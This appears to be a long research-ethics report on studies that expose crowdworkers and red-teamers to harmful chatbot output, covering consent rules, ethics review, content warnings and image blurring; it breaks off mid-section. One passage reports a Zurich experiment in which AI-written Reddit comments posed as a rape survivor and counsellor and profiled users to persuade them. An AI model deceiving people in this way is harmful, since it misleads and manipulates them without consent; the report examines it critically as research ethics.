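Before someone takes part, researchers must normally explain the study's purpose, what it involves and how long it lasts. They must also describe any "reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts" and say whom to contact with questions or after an injury. They must tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they can stop at any time without a penalty or losing benefits they are entitled to. In general, researchers must provide the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take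 part. A consent form that mentions only "online comments" would not meet this standard if participants will see racist abuse.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. Above that level, researchers must also say whether treatment or compensation is available for injuries, and an ethics board can't waive consent. Planning a holiday with ChatGPT for an hour is surely minimal risk, because millions of people do this anyway. Asking people to provoke a chatbot into insulting their own group is harder to classify. The task clearly distressed the Korean red-teamers, but they already faced the same stereotype in ordinary life. If the comparison is with participants' own lives, researchers could expose the people who suffer the most abuse to more of it and still call the risk minimal. Comparing the risk with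 the general population's daily life avoids this.

Canada's national policy, the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, uses participants' own everyday lives as the comparison, so it is open to this objection. But it is much clearer than the Common Rule about payment. Participants who withdraw still get the full amount if the study offered a lump sum, or a share in proportion to what they did if it paid in stages.

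Some American studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule, including those using "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks such as playing an online game. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, said in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that ethics board review would add little protection for these studies because the risk is low and participants agree beforehand. Researchers can't use this exemption if they have reason to think participants will find the task offensive or embarrassing, which should rule out most studies that show people hate speech.

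Yet the seven academics Qian and colleagues interviewed, all of whom had posted tasks with sensitive content, said their ethics boards had classed their research as exempt. The boards may have relied on a different exemption, such as the one for anonymous surveys. Either way, the federal list of what a consent form must contain did not apply to those studies.

### Why much AI work escapes review

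Annotators may not count as research subjects at all. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person *about* whom a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that labels come *from* annotators but usually aren't about them. When a worker marks a chatbot's reply as threatening, the researcher learns something about the reply. The argument goes like this:

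1. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves.
2. A task should have the same classification whoever does it.
3. So a crowdworker who labels data is helping the research team and isn't a subject of the research.

This reading of the definition seems sensible, but not all universities share it. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things or policies may not count as research on people. Loyola University includes any research for publication that interacts with participants through surveys, interviews or assessments. The same labelling task could therefore need review at one university but not the other.

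Oddly, the definition also means that showing annotators the texts probably doesn't require review, but asking how the texts made them feel and publishing the answers probably does, because that collects information about the annotators.

The rules also leave a loophole when two teams split the work. One team might pay crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then release the conversations with a code number for each worker. A second team could use those numbers to study which workers were best at writing offensive messages. The two teams may not need ethics review, because the first analysed nothing about the workers and the second never dealt with them, although a single team doing both would. Kaushik and colleagues propose also requiring review when researchers release such data. Because a team could still split its own work into two protocols without releasing anything,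 they also want ethics boards to look at related studies together.

Some argue that ethics boards should not treat every crowdworker as a research subject, and that employment and workplace safety rules should protect the rest. Qian and colleagues urge boards to consider recognising crowdworkers as subjects when the content is sensitive. The first view is tidier in principle, because reading abuse for pay is a workplace hazard whether or not anyone publishes a paper. But crowdworkers usually lack employee benefits and have few employment rights, so for now an ethics board may be the only body that would review the task.

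Companies can also argue that they were just improving a product, since the Common Rule covers only work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that this should excuse anyone from research ethics. The argument is especially weak when the company publishes its findings for others to learn from. But a company that pays for its own tests is generally outside the rule anyway. Some have set up their own review, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019. Qian and colleagues say that work a company doesn't plan to publish may go through an opaque internal compliance check or no review at all.

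### How often papers mention review, consent and pay

McKee used a language model to read 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. It found 838 that had collected new data from people, and then checked what each one reported.

| Share of these papers that mention | Both conferences | AAAI, 2021–2023 | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 25.8% | 9.9% | 53.6% |
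| Consent | 17.5% | 2.6% | 43.8% |
| Payment | 24.6% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The model probably made some mistakes, and McKee describes only spot checks for wrongly included papers, but these mistakes are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap between the conferences in reports of ethics review. Such reports were rarer in language research, where a lot of toxicity labelling takes place. Kaushik and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers from 2015 to 2020 (about 2%) mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

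A study may have obtained consent even if the paper describing it doesn't say so. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports that papers from 2018 to 2025 often omit annotators' pay and training, and likewise treats this as a gap in reporting, not as proof of bad practice. For hate speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted only 14 papers that stated they had ethics approval or an exemption. Another 27 discussed ethics without saying whether anyone had reviewed the work, and nine discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers.

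Conferences have started to ask authors how they treated participants. According to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), the checklist for EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, has separate items on instructions, pay, consent and ethics approval. The NeurIPS checklist covers whether participants faced risks and whether researchers told them. But authors can answer that the question doesn't apply. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, gives that answer on the grounds that its human experts only labelled text from AI systems and benchmarks. This reasoning relies on the from/about distinction. It may be correct under the rules, but it doesn't tell readers what the experts had to read or whether anyone warned them.

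Other researchers have been more careful and asked ethics boards to review labelling work. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four part-time workers labelled online text for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. Because the text could be toxic and might affect the workers' mental health, the researchers obtained two separate ethics approvals and had each worker sign a consent form.

### What universities now suggest

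Rutgers University's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (November 2025 version) provides sample wording for studies that use AI. Its list of possible risks includes: "Rarely, harmful or offensive AI-generated content may appear." The researcher fills in what participants should do if that happens. Participants are also told that they will have support and may stop or ask for an alternative without AI at any time. Rutgers recommends writing at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

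This is a good start, and it goes further than some other guidance. The University of Wisconsin-La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* mentions studies in which people talk to a chatbot, but it mainly covers privacy and telling participants that AI is handling their data. It has no advice on harmful output.

The word "rarely" in the Rutgers sample is probably accurate for a study of a mainstream assistant but not for a red-teaming session, so a researcher who copies the sentence without checking makes an unsupported factual claim. "Harmful or offensive" is also too broad to help someone who can tolerate swearing but recently lost a friend to suicide. Researchers are meant to adapt the wording, so both problems are easy to fix.

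### How task designers decide what to say

Crowdworkers often depend on the task designer to tell them what a task involves. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most had posted tasks on hate speech or stereotypes, and nine had asked workers to write prompts that would make a model produce unwanted output.

Most designers knew the material could upset people, but they judged how much by intuition. Without asking the crowdworkers, one designer assumed they had already seen such material online, another reviewed the content with colleagues and agreed on a limit, and a third looked at how much of the material was negative before deciding whether to warn anyone.

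The designers' warnings differed just as much. Some thought an accurate description of the task was enough. One added keywords such as "toxicity" because the platform had a box for keywords. Others used a vague phrase about sensitive or controversial material, and a few named the type of content or its possible effects, such as fear and depression. One worker told a designer that a task had given him PTSD, and others wrote that they had been unprepared and would have liked a warning. Some designers added warnings only after messages like these. One had stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerate when invited to complain.

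Companies seldom enforced their own guidelines. One designer said there would be "no consequences" for failing to inform workers, and another reused a supervisor's template without changing it. Only one designer described a department that checked every part of a task before it went online.

The main argument against detailed warnings was data quality. Designers worried about priming, because people who expect to see bias may find more of it. They also worried about selection, because a warning may drive away the people who would react most strongly, and a model trained on the judgements of those who remain might be too permissive. One designer therefore left Prolific's screening filters off to get responses from more sensitive people. That makes sense statistically, but it means recruiting people because the content is likely to bother them, which is a reason to tell them more.

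Other designers thought warnings improved the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Some also said that designers with a good reputation attract careful workers. Qian and colleagues argue that designers don't have to choose between disclosure and quality. They point out that there is little research showing that disclosure does damage, but there is also little showing that it doesn't. Priming is a real concern in a study of first reactions to offensive text, but someone labelling a thousand replies will discover what they contain within minutes, with or without a warning.

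The interviewees were volunteers describing their own conduct, and nearly all were in the United States. Designers who never think about the subject are less likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

### Where workers, designers and platforms disagree

Some of the same researchers then asked all three groups what better disclosure would look like. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) met individually with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of two platforms for about an hour each, which let workers criticise designers freely. Each participant described their ideal system, then commented on mock-ups of warnings and opt-outs. The warnings ranged from a one-line label to a warning with examples and a severity rating, and the opt-outs ranged from none to filters for particular topics.

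| Question | Workers | Task designers | Platform representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed should warnings be? | Specific enough to decide, for example what the images show | Many feared that detail would put people off | One suggested giving odds, such as 1 in 100 |
| Should workers be able to filter out sensitive tasks? | Some wanted filters by topic; others preferred to judge each task and not lose work | Worried about having too few participants, or too little variety | Liked topic filters but lacked reliably labelled tasks |
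| What if someone stops halfway? | No penalty, and at least part of the pay | Wanted finished work, but some would pay for part | Wanted to avoid mass abandonment |
| Who answers for a bad warning? | The designer, with the platform enforcing it | Wanted the last word on wording | Could offer a contact person or counsellor |

The dispute about detail arises partly because people interpret "sensitive" differently. One designer took it to mean workers' private information, another thought of Netflix labels, and a third thought of topics that upset only people with a certain history, such as victims of cyberbullying. A worker described an upsetting task whose designer had apparently seen nothing sensitive in it. Workers therefore learn very little from a "sensitive content" label, and naming the content would be better than trying to agree on a definition.

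Opt-outs caused a different problem because workers saw them as a promise. One said that someone who had answered no shouldn't see such content again. A platform representative said that asking people to opt in gives the company "some cover". Filters also depend on people knowing their limits. One worker found out that they couldn't bear to watch people get injured only when a task showed it, and another had become used to harmful material. A setting that people choose once, when they open an account, won't reflect what they later learn about their limits or how their tolerance changes.

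One worker rejected the usual list of outside helplines, arguing that the designer had set the task and so should provide the help. That may be unrealistic for a doctoral student with a small budget, but they can still answer messages on the day of the study.

Qian and colleagues conclude that specific warnings would benefit everyone, because workers who know what to expect are more likely to finish and to come back. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Three representatives are also too few to represent the whole industry, and the workers were people who had stayed in this kind of work.

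Prolific, which 19 of the 23 designers in the earlier interviews had used, already has some of what these groups asked for. Researchers creating a study there use a setting to indicate whether it involves sensitive topics or explicit or disturbing content. They can add keywords, and Prolific tells them in its guidance to put a warning in the description. They can also limit the study to workers who have agreed to see such material, and workers can report a task for review. Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers less, mainly a requirement that workers on adult content be at least 18.

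The setting still depends on researchers recognising that their study involves sensitive content. One designer in the co-design sessions "very rarely" read the platform's definition of sensitive content because it seemed obvious. The setting also suits studies with a fixed set of texts better than those with a live chatbot, since researchers running an ordinary chat study may see no reason to switch it on.

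### When nobody knows what the chatbot will write

A researcher can read a set of texts before showing it to anyone, but a chatbot generates its replies during the conversation. The Common Rule's optional statement about "currently unforeseeable" risks is usually the wrong way to disclose what a chatbot might say, because the possibility of an insult or bad advice about suicide is well known, even if nobody can foresee a particular reply. McKee lists toxic language from chatbots among the risks researchers should plan for and recommends testing a system thoroughly before using it in a study.

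A pilot can turn this general risk into an approximate figure, although a proper estimate depends on the content filter in use. A pilot can't cover everything, because participants bring up subjects the research team didn't anticipate. Researchers can handle this by asking for consent again when the situation changes. If a conversation about exercise turns to an eating disorder, for example, the software could pause and ask whether the person wants to continue. One designer in the 2025 interviews did something similar, checking partway through a task whether workers wanted to go on.

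Even a perfect forecast would not protect participants by itself. Its purpose is to let them decide whether to take part, and that choice would matter even if warnings did not reduce distress. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### When stopping costs money

In interviews, Qian and colleagues found that one designer told workers they could leave at any time and that it wouldn't affect them negatively, but those who left early got no pay. This may not break the Common Rule, which protects only benefits a person is "otherwise entitled" to. If the terms say that payment depends on finishing, a researcher can argue that someone who leaves early was never entitled to it.

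Suppose a task pays $12 for an hour, and a worker becomes upset after 45 minutes. If pay depends on finishing, the last 15 minutes are worth the whole $12, or $48 an hour, so the reward for continuing is greatest when the worker has seen the most. If pay is proportional to time, the worker has already earned $9 and gives up only $3 by leaving. If everyone gets the full amount, the worker loses nothing by leaving. A few people will leave immediately and still be paid, but in most studies that costs little compared with the researchers' own time.

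McKee recommends proportional pay for unfinished work. Several workers in the co-design sessions asked for the same, and at least one designer agreed, partly because partial work is still useful. Other designers feared that higher rates for disturbing tasks would tempt people to ignore the warning, and one proposed not telling workers about the extra pay. But workers need to know what they will be paid to weigh it against the risk. It is better to pay well and let people keep the money if they stop.

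Workers who abandon a task may fear for their standing on the platform as well as their pay, and paying them in full won't help with that if the researcher also rejects their work. Rutgers also suggests telling participants that, even if they withdraw, their data usually can't be removed once it has been used to train an AI model.

### When disclosure would spoil the study

Some experiments depend on withholding information from participants. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without telling readers that AI had written them. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers also had an AI model guess the original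 poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the experiment unrealistic and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments, but this advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university at first told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. It also formally warned the lead researcher, and the team later decided not to publish.

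Most of these comments would have passed a toxicity filter, which checks for harmful wording and can't detect the kind of harm people objected to. They were angry that strangers had experimented on them, and that some of them had answered an invented account of rape as if it were real.

The Common Rule didn't apply in Switzerland, but its conditions for waiving consent are a useful test. The risk must be minimal, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare. Researchers should also give participants relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich study looks weak on the first three. Invented stories of abuse could hurt readers who had been abused, and guessing people's ethnicity and politics in order to persuade them affects their rights even if it causes no distress. The research was also possible in other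 ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users.

As a compromise, researchers can ask participants for permission to mislead them. The exemption for benign tasks allows deception if participants agree beforehand that they will be "unaware of or misled" about the study's nature or purpose. Forum users could have volunteered for a month in which some replies might come from AI, without learning which ones. They would have been more suspicious than usual, making the results less realistic. That loss is real but fairly small if the alternative is experimenting on people who never agreed.

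In most studies of harmful output, the conflict between disclosure and study design is milder, because researchers need to hide what they are measuring but not what might hurt participants. A team testing whether people notice sexist advice can warn them that replies may be offensive and explain what it was measuring at the end. A warning would defeat the purpose only in studies of how people react to unexpected abuse, which would be hard to classify as minimal risk.

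### A model consent clause

This clause is for a study in which people read a chatbot's replies for an hour. The figures are invented, and researchers would replace them with their own.

> You will read 30 replies from an AI chatbot. Some may insult people because of their race or religion, and some may describe suicide. In our trial run, about 4 in 10 people saw at least one reply like this. We can't predict what you will see. It may upset you, and the feeling could last after the study ends. You can skip any reply or stop at any time, and you don't have to say why. You will still get the full $12, and we won't reject your work. If you want to talk to someone, you can message our team during the study or call the free helpline on this page. We will write to you in a week to ask how you are.

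- **The kinds of content.** People disagree about what "sensitive" means, but they know whether they want to read about suicide.
- **The number.** "Rarely" could mean anything. A figure for each person is also easier to use than a rate per reply, which sounds small even when many people will see something.
- **"We can't predict what you will see."** A pilot can miss things, and a participant who meets something worse than the examples should know that the team never promised otherwise.
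- **The possible effects.** The Common Rule asks for discomforts as well as risks. The clause doesn't quote rates of illness among content moderators, whose exposure is far greater.
- **Skipping and stopping.** Someone with one painful subject can avoid it and still take part. Not having to give a reason spares them from explaining a private loss to a stranger.
- **Full pay and no rejection.** Without these, the right to stop is worth least to the people who most need the money.
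- **The team's own contact.** A helpline can't explain the study or remove a faulty task, and a message to the team may protect the next participant.
- **The message a week later.** Bad sleep and unwanted memories can begin after the session, and people who feel ashamed may not write first.

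## Experiments on content warnings

A content warning could help by preparing people for the material, so that it upsets them less, or by letting them choose not to look. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on students and internet users who read violent stories, watched distressing films or looked at unpleasant photographs. The warnings did not make the material less upsetting, and few people used them to avoid it, but they did make people more anxious while they waited to see it. The results apply to AI output only by analogy.

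### The usual experiment

Sanson, Strange and Garry (2019), in *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful*, describe six experiments with a total of 1,394 people, which went roughly like this:

1. Participants rated how strongly they felt each of ten unpleasant emotions "right now", from 1 to 5, for a total between 10 and 50.
2. A random half saw a warning, for example that a video might contain graphic footage of a fatal car crash and that they might find it disturbing. The other half saw nothing.
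3. Everyone read the story or watched the film.
4. Participants rated their mood again and answered questions about intrusive thoughts and attempts to avoid reminders of the material.

Researchers randomly choose who sees the warning, so the two groups should be alike in other ways, and the warning is the most likely cause of any large difference in their later moods. Sanson and colleagues found almost no difference between the groups in mood, intrusive thoughts or avoidance. The results were similar for people with a history of trauma.

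Participants were told that the study was about learning or writing styles, so the unwarned group had received no warning at all. Many researchers can't conceal the topic this way, because their ethics boards expect the consent form to mention distressing material. If everyone has read such a form, the experiment compares people warned twice with people warned once, and it may fail to detect an effect that the first warning has already had on both groups.

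### Twelve studies combined

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the results of 12 studies. The table's study count comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Its effect sizes come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, which summarises a 2022 preprint, so the published figures may differ slightly. The effect size *d* is the difference between the average scores of the warned and unwarned groups, divided by how much scores vary within a group.

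| Outcome | Studies | *d* | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

A *d* of 0.43 means the typical warned person was more anxious beforehand than about two-thirds of unwarned people. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large.

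The result for distress is much more precise. At the favourable end of the interval, warnings would reduce distress by 0.05 of the usual variation in scores. If scores on the 10-to-50 mood scale typically vary by 8 points, that is a reduction of 0.4 points. According to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023), only two of the 144 effect sizes in the analysis came from samples without any trauma survivors, so the research was not limited to people with no trauma to be reminded of.

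The comprehension result is mildly reassuring for task designers who worry that warnings will spoil their data. But a warning could still affect how toxic people judge a passage to be, even if it doesn't affect how well they understand it.

### Forbidden fruit

Content warnings made little difference to how many people viewed the material, and in some experiments they made people more likely to choose it. In one study, participants choosing between articles with and without warnings more often picked the ones with warnings. Psychologists call this a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which restricting something makes people want it more.

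Curiosity may be a better explanation than the appeal of the forbidden for why people uncover images despite a warning. For her doctoral thesis, *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) built an imitation Instagram feed that covered unpleasant images with a blur and a warning, as Instagram does. Participants could uncover an image or move on. The reason they endorsed most strongly for uncovering an image was that they wanted to know what it was, and they uncovered images least often when the screen included a description. If the main attraction were that the image was forbidden, a description should not have put them off.

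A diary study recorded how 261 people aged 17 to 25 responded to content warnings in daily life over a week. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that about 11% always avoided the content and more than a third always viewed it. About half must therefore have viewed some of it and skipped the rest, for reasons such as a dislike of animal cruelty or the mood they were in. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports only that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content, which makes avoidance sound rarer than it was. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much participants would have skipped without warnings.

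### Blurred screens

In two studies in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022), 80–85% of people said they would uncover a screened image or actually did so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) reports similar results with a series of screens.

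*A nervous wait* (2023) describes three experiments on how such screens affect mood. In the first, 263 American crowdworkers spent five minutes on the imitation feed. They uncovered 71% of the unpleasant images on average, and their anxiety rose. Either the images or the screens may have caused the increase.

The second experiment separated the two. None of its 203 participants saw any unpleasant images. One group saw 20 blurred screens with warnings among ordinary photographs, and the other saw plain grey squares in place of the blurred screens. Anxiety rose in the first group (*d* = 0.39) and hardly changed in the second (*d* = 0.02). Anxiety didn't rise even among people who guessed that the grey squares hid something unpleasant, so the warnings themselves seem to have increased it.

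In the third experiment, 220 people saw 20 unpleasant images, with or without a warning screen before each one. The screens did little to protect people. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, by similar amounts, and the data were about six times as likely if the screens had no effect on anxiety as if they had one. For negative mood, the data were only about twice as likely if the screens had no effect, so the screens may have slightly worsened people's mood.

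### Better wording and instructions

*How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning about the violence and possible reactions, such as anxiety and intrusive memories. Another read only that the content might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. The groups were equally anxious after the film. But over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more intrusive memories than those who had read the detailed one. They were also less confident that they could cope with such memories.

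The difference in intrusions could be due to chance, because each group had only about 48 people and overall distress did not differ between them. In *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, a summary of this and a second study, Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) say that warnings help most when they specify the content and the likely reactions. In the film experiment, though, people given a vague warning had extra intrusions, while those given a specific warning or only an age restriction did not. A specific warning may help mainly by avoiding the harm of a vague one.

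Too much detail in a warning may also cause harm. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) reports that detailed descriptions of images increased anxiety, while brief ones did not. A sensible compromise is to name the kind of content and possible reactions to it, without describing the scene.

Teaching people how to manage their reaction to an image may help more than warning them about it. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two studies of screens with such instructions. In the first, researchers trained participants in distraction and reappraisal, which means thinking about an image in a less upsetting way. Participants reported less distress after images with either instruction than after images with none. Each person saw every kind of screen and could have guessed what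 the researchers hoped to find. But the second study randomly gave some people distraction instructions and others none, and distraction again reduced distress.

This is promising for people who scroll past a picture, but less so for annotators, who can't judge a text properly while thinking about something else. Reappraisal would suit them better. For example, an annotator could remember that a program wrote the threat and nobody intends to carry it out. However, these studies tested images, not text.

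### What people expect of warnings

In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) asked German students how warnings would affect them and other people. They analyzed responses from 198 students, after excluding seven who already knew the meta-analysis.

| Expected effect of a warning | On themselves | On others | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less upset by the material | 31% | 42% | No effect |
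| More upset by the material | 37% | 43% | No effect |
| Avoid the material | 48% | 71% | Little or no effect |
| More anxious beforehand | 60% | 73% | Confirmed |
| Understand the material better | 44% | 47% | No effect |

Most students correctly expected warnings to cause anxiety. They overestimated how much warnings would lead people, especially other people, to avoid the material, and many expected warnings to improve comprehension. Only a minority thought warnings would make the material less upsetting, yet 83% wanted them before potentially upsetting material. Sevincer and colleagues call this combination perhaps paradoxical. It makes sense if students want to decide whether to view the material and are willing to accept some nervousness to do so.

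People with experience of self-harm also disagree about how a warning would affect them. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, surveyed 5,294 social media users, 95% of whom had self-harmed. More than 90% said they were likely or very likely to click on a post behind a general warning. If the warning specifically mentioned self-harm, 35% said they would be less likely to click, 37% said more likely, and the rest said neither. Because the first two groups are nearly equal in size, an experiment that measured only average avoidance might find no effect even if the warning changed most people's behaviour.

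In interviews, some participants said warnings let them choose whether to view the content. One thought this was useful "because not everything will provoke the same responses in people", and another said they scrolled past. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people don't always do what they say they would.

The 37% are a serious concern because about three-quarters of the respondents who had self-harmed said that seeing such content online had led them to harm themselves more severely. A specific warning helps some people at risk stay away but may attract others, so researchers should also screen applicants or leave the material out.

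### Warnings as a way to choose

The best defence of content warnings is that they give people a choice. A nut label on a biscuit is useful if it lets people with allergies avoid the nuts, even if most shoppers buy the biscuit anyway. The usual experiment shows the material to everyone, so it cannot detect any benefit to people who would have declined to see it. A null result for distress therefore shows only that warnings are poor preparation for the material.

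Some people decline to view content for reasons that have little to do with distress and that a mood questionnaire would not measure. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* gives the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, for whom seeing the image or name of someone who has died can violate a strongly held cultural prohibition.

A content warning is useful only if people can decline to look, and many participants in these experiments may have felt that they couldn't. Victoria Bridgland, who led the meta-analysis, told Dolan that taking part in a laboratory study is "inherently coercive". In the first experiment in *A nervous wait*, the researchers excluded 34 of their 300 recruits for uncovering images in the belief that the task required it. All participants had also been told that there would be questions about the images at the end, which gave them a good reason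 to look. Low avoidance under these conditions doesn't show what people would do if they could decline freely.

A warning also has to say specifically what the content shows. Instagram's usual wording, that a photo "may contain graphic or violent content", doesn't help someone who can bear a picture of a wound but not of a dead animal. This may be one reason why people with symptoms of depression or trauma were no more likely than others to avoid screened images. It doesn't fully explain the result, because the diary study also found no extra avoidance among people with more symptoms, who were free not to look. If warnings mainly help vulnerable people stay away, we would expect some sign of it. But a depression score doesn't identify someone who lost a brother to suicide and wants to avoid only that subject.

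Few AI studies meet both conditions. Task designers often write only that content may be sensitive, and some pay nothing to people who leave early. Naming the topics in the advertisement would let people decide before they spend any time. To test this, researchers could randomly give applicants either a specific or a vague notice and offer everyone a harmless task at the same pay. They could then ask participants whether they regretted their decision.

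The evidence is weaker for another defence of warnings, that they show respect. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Sending Signals*, randomly assigned 738 American students to watch videos of short lectures on trauma, some with a warning. The warnings had no overall effect on how caring or trustworthy the instructors seemed. In the film experiment, too, people felt respected whether or not they had read a warning. The argument that warnings give people a choice doesn't depend on their feeling respected, since someone who avoids a painful subject benefits either way.

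### From films to chatbot replies

Most of these experiments tested adults in Western countries in a single session. The few with a later follow-up had conflicting results. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes one in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault after a positive, negative or neutral warning. Their distress had faded at follow-ups two and 14 days later, whichever warning they had read. PsyPost's *Trigger warnings might prolong the aversive aspects of negative memories* (2022) describes another, in which participants recalled a bad event from their own lives. Those who were warned found this no more distressing at the time, but reported a greater impact from the event at the second session. Recalling one's own past differs from reading a chatbot's reply, so this result may be less relevant to AI-generated content.

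In experiments, the distressing film nearly always follows the warning, but a participant in an ordinary chatbot study may read the warning and never see anything harmful. The closest comparison is the experiment in which people became more anxious after seeing 20 warning screens and no unpleasant images. Putting a warning before every reply from a mainstream assistant could therefore cause more anxiety than the replies do. One specific notice at the start would give people the same choice with much less repetition.

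Exaggerating the danger may also do harm, because people who expect to feel bad may notice and report more symptoms, as patients sometimes do after hearing about a drug's side effects. *Informed consent content in research with survivors of psychological trauma* reports that consent forms in more than a third of the dissertations examined described the risk as severe, which the evidence did not support. However, the wording may not always matter. In *A Study of the Impact of Informed Consent Procedures on Participant Responses*, 145 students completed one of five versions of a consent procedure before answering questions about trauma, and their reactions did not differ across the five.

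Unlike someone who sees one film, a crowdworker who takes similar tasks every week learns from experience whether warnings are accurate. If most tasks marked "sensitive" are harmless, the worker may start to ignore the label, including on the task that would hurt them. Warnings that are specific and usually right could instead become more useful with repetition. An experiment with a single session can't show either effect.

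## Trials of blurring, paraphrasing, breaks and psychological support

Some people have to look at harmful material because their task is to judge it, so a warning that lets them leave isn't enough protection. Researchers have tried making the material milder, adding pleasant breaks and teaching people to cope. Participants often said these measures helped, but most trials found little or no measurable benefit. All the trials used human-made material, so the results apply to AI output only by analogy.

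### Grey and blurred images

Facebook lets its moderators turn images grey or blur them. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested both changes on Google moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either grey images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Their positive feelings increased with grey images and decreased with blurred ones, which they found frustrating. Neither change affected their negative feelings. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so the improvement with grey images could also have come from an easier batch of work or the novelty of the tool.

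Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, gave some crowdworkers control over the blur. Each worker sorted nine images, three of them sexual, three violent and three harmless. One group saw the images clearly, and two saw them with a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with a slider, one could click to clear small areas permanently, and one could hover the mouse to clear them briefly.

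The medium fixed blur reduced accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and the strong one by 26.9. With the adjustable blurs, people were about as fast and accurate as with clear images. People who used the slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw clear images, and those who hovered reported less emotional exhaustion. Forty percent of the people who saw clear images agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 18% of those who hovered and 51% of those who clicked. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design.

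The evidence for that recommendation is weak. The groups did not differ significantly in negative feelings or comfort. With five kinds of blur and several questionnaires, one or two good results could easily be due to chance. People did the task for about 14 minutes, then answered questions about exhaustion by imagining that they did the job every day. Their answers may partly reflect how annoying each tool was, which would explain why clicking did worse than no blur.

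A larger experiment found no benefit from grey or blurred images. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, asked 309 American crowdworkers to judge 32 images against Facebook's rules. Twenty-four of the images were unpleasant, including some of dead bodies, torture or self-harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all the images unaltered, in grey or with a fixed blur, and didn't tell them that the changes might protect them. Afterwards, participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind unprompted.

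Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts in all three groups. The number of intrusions did not differ significantly either. The blur group had 1.42 times as many intrusions as the group that saw unaltered images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.12, so a substantial reduction is unlikely and an increase is possible. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. That could explain why the blur didn't help, but the experiment didn't test this.

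### How a Bayes factor can support "no effect"

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a treatment failed, because the study may have been too small to detect the benefit. A Bayes factor addresses this by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data:

*BF*₁₀ = *P*(data | there is an effect) ÷ *P*(data | there is no effect)

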